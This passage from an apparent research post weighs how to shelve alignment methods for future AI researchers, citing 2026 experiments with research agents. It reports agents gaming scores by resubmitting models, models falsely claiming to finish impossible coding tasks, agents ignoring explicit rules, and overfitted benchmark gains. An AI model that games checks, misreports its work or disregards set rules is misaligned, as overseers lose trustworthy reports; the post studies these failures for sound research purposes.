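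AI agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas of language models and the other on detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents had six days and $3,000 in model fees for each question, plus computing for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

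The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed GPU machines. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but they dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. One of the human authors called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults in both papers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

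| Experiment | Was there a clear score? | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | $18,000 in total | 0.97, against 0.23 for two people |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Up to $960 in model fees for each failure | Reduced all ten failures |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No | $1,000 and $1,200 in model fees | Authors rejected both papers |

Money doesn't explain the difference. The rejected papers cost slightly more in model fees than a successful run by Chen and colleagues' agents, and the agents that wrote them left more than half of their budgets unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

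This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the researchers who ran the study disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. The researchers plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Even so, the way these agents failed is especially dangerous for a method that has already failed once. An agent that takes over the method might run another weak test, get another poor result and argue thoroughly for dropping it. The organisation would then have two negative results, though the second might be almost no evidence against the method.

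### Failed methods that have no clear score

Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to measure. They originally called the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title describes the evidence better. Passing expert review is a harder test than beating an untrained model, so the lack of a score may not explain all of the difference. But it probably explains a lot, since an agent with a score can see within an hour or so that an idea isn't working and try another.

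The hypothetical tampering tool has a suitable score, because people have labelled the jobs and can count how many the tool flags. Sparse autoencoders have a suitable score for detecting harmful requests, but not for finding problems that nobody thought to look for. To give agents a score for finding such problems, somebody would first have to build something like the hidden-goal exercise on a larger scale.

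A clear score can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material that a model reads), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two similar benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, the method closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other. AI agents could likewise have improved the reconstruction accuracy of SAEs much faster than people did, without making the SAEs more useful.

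A good measure of success also makes the failed method less important. If an organisation asks agents to catch as many tampered jobs as possible, the agents may improve the linear probe and never open the tool's code. That would be a good result, but it would come more from having labelled jobs than from anyone's confidence in the tool.

### Whether people could trust the repair

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI-written alignment research could mislead people even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. Training rewards AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may also share mistakes. Ten papers that all appear to show a model is safe might depend on one false assumption, and someone who treated them as independent would be far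 too confident.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also list choosing between research directions as a task that people are bad at judging. An organisation therefore can't avoid the problem by asking AI whether a failed method is worth trying again.

Cheating is easier to catch. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of those cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. The rate is fairly low, but the agents were working on problems they could make progress on. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Fixing a method that can never work, such as contrast-consistent search, is also an impossible task, and the people who assign it usually don't know that.

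People could check a claimed repair of the tampering tool on fresh jobs that they had labelled themselves. But if the method is meant to reveal whether a very capable model is scheming, they may have nothing to check it against.

### Who would choose the method

One commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, pointed out that AI researchers will work on a method only if the leaders of an AI company choose it, or defer to AI systems that do. If the leaders don't respect the method, the preparatory work will probably be wasted. He concluded that researchers should make their work credible and agree on how it would help. This is hard for a method that has just failed a test.

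johnswentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter, because no company was far ahead and outsiders could direct a nearly leading model themselves as long as one company kept selling one. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies control most of the compute and would keep more of it for their own research once AI made that research faster. johnswentworth doubted that compute would be the bottleneck in alignment research. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought companies might stop selling their best models once these became too useful for cyberattacks or for starting rival businesses. If progress accelerated, a model 90 days behind the best could be far weaker.

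The 2026 experiments give each side some support. A small outside group can afford a run that costs about $1,000 in model fees, and Kirgis and colleagues ran theirs without working for an AI company. But they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. Larger experiments also need much more compute. Chen and colleagues gave 12 agents eight GPUs each for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours, to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. Someone whose method needs only small models could reasonably plan to direct the AI themselves, but someone whose method is meant to work at frontier scale would still need a company's help.

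### If research gets faster but the deadline gets closer

In the worked example at m = 3, waiting is worth 5.0 units and the alternative 5.7. If AI labour cuts all research delays to a third, the variant takes one year and the alternative six months. Waiting is then worth 10 × 2^(−1/3), or 7.9 units, and the alternative is worth 8 × 2^(−0.5/3), or 7.1. Waiting is now the better choice because the slower project gains more from the extra speed.

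But the same labour can also make AI more capable sooner. If it cuts the median time left to one year, the values return to 5.0 and 5.7, because the chance of being ready in time depends only on the ratio L/m, and both L and m have been divided by three.

| Effect of AI labour | Waiting | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| All research takes a third as long | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| All research takes a third as long, and m falls to 1.5 years | 6.3 | 6.3 |
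| All research takes a third as long, and m falls to one year | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Only the alternative speeds up, and m falls to one year | 1.3 | 5.7 |

The worst case for waiting is quite plausible if the alternative has a clear score and the variant doesn't. Chen and colleagues have a related worry that alignment research as a whole could progress more slowly than capabilities research, even with plenty of AI labour. Some alignment failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days, which makes experiments slow, while capabilities research gets feedback more easily.

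These figures assume that the AI labour is available today. If it comes later, the team can do better by leaving the variant to AI and working on the other project in the meantime. Suppose AI researchers arrive in two years, work three times as fast as people and don't change the deadline. If ten people start the variant today, they will have done two years of the work by then, and AI can finish it in four months. If the team leaves the whole variant to AI, it will be ready in three years. Starting today therefore gains eight months, which is worth about 0.8 units, but it uses 20 researcher-years that would be worth about 3.8 units in the other project.

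*You should delay engineering heavy research* illustrates this with space travel. A probe that leaves for Alpha Centauri in 2025 will probably arrive after one that leaves in 2040 with a better engine. The post recommends delay only when the value of the work doesn't depend critically on timing, but the value of an alignment repair does depend on it. The team in this example is still better off leaving the variant to AI, because even if nobody ever gives AI the job, the team will have done the other project, which was already worth more.

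### Whether a head start helps

One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, guessed, without giving a calculation, that short timelines make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful. Time spent on distant theory can't go to monitoring current systems or to policy, and he doubted that half-finished theory would help a future AI enough to make up for that. He also suspected that researchers who had invested in slow work liked the argument because it justified continuing. A tenfold loss would reduce the variant in the worked example from 10 units to 1, which would be a strong reason not to spend years preparing the method for AI.

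It is a much weaker reason to skip leaving good records. At m = 3, two weeks of one researcher's time is worth about 0.007 units in the other project. A variant that works in time is worth 100 units, so spending those two weeks on records is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting such a variant by about one in 14,000.

Charbel-Raphaël also worried that a flawed agenda would entrench bad ideas in the AI that inherits it. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence about this. They started 30 runs with an idea from one of the human researchers and 30 without, and the two groups did about equally well. The human ideas did no noticeable harm, probably because the agents were allowed to drop an idea after a fair try and could use a score to decide when. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such score, and they rarely started over.

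On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method shared a basic mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, and the agents found it without a person suggesting it. But both groups of runs had read a survey of published methods, so they all benefited from earlier research. In a separate test on sycophancy without internet access, agents with such a survey closed 29% of the gap and agents without one closed 21%. Agents that could see one another's results closed 23%, compared with 17% for agents that couldn't. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than these differences, so this is weak evidence that a record of what others have tried helps more than a suggestion about where to start.

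### What to keep when shelving a method

A person or AI system resuming a shelved method will need the code, a benchmark, a record of failed attempts and the reason for stopping. The agents of 2026 were good at engineering and poor at judgement, so a team with two weeks left should probably spend little time tidying its code. The code has to be complete, however, and the team should keep the exact models and data it used, because an agent that can repair a broken script still can't recover a model once every copy is deleted.

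For the tampering tool, the benchmark would include the labelled jobs, the limit on false alarms and the probe's scores. It should also include jobs from other coding assistants, because a repair that works on one assistant's jobs may not work on another's. The team should keep some jobs private, as Chen and colleagues did by storing their final test under an account the agents couldn't read.

The benchmark also has to measure side effects. In the week-long experiment on the 32-billion-parameter model, one trained model scored 48 on safety but had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best model without an unacceptable side effect scored only 22. For the tool, the benchmark needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise an agent could catch every tampered job by flagging every job.

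The record of failed attempts should give the size of each test. Seeing no improvement on 20 jobs is a reason to try again with more, but seeing none on 2,000 probably isn't. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote survey entries that could serve as a template. Each entry explains the idea and when it should help, then gives the steps and settings needed to reproduce it. Before training, the agents also wrote a short paper on each new method and couldn't change it after seeing the result, which makes it harder to invent a better explanation afterwards.

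A team can easily leave out its reason for stopping, because everyone on the team already knows it. But a successor should respond differently to "the principle is wrong", "the model was too small" and "we had more urgent work". If a team stopped because a repair would take three years, that reason no longer applies once AI can do the repair in three months.

All this should be short. Kirgis and colleagues' agents read explicit rules about exploration time and paper length, then ignored them as the days went on. The software that runs the tests should enforce any rule that matters, such as a minimum test size.

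Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, logs and code from completed research projects and measuring how well they can continue the work. Before a team breaks up, it could run a similar test by giving an agent the shelved files, asking it to reproduce the negative result and attempt one repair, and seeing what it misunderstands. The people who know what is missing from the files would still be there to add it. Based on the 2026 figures, the test might cost about $1,000 in model fees.
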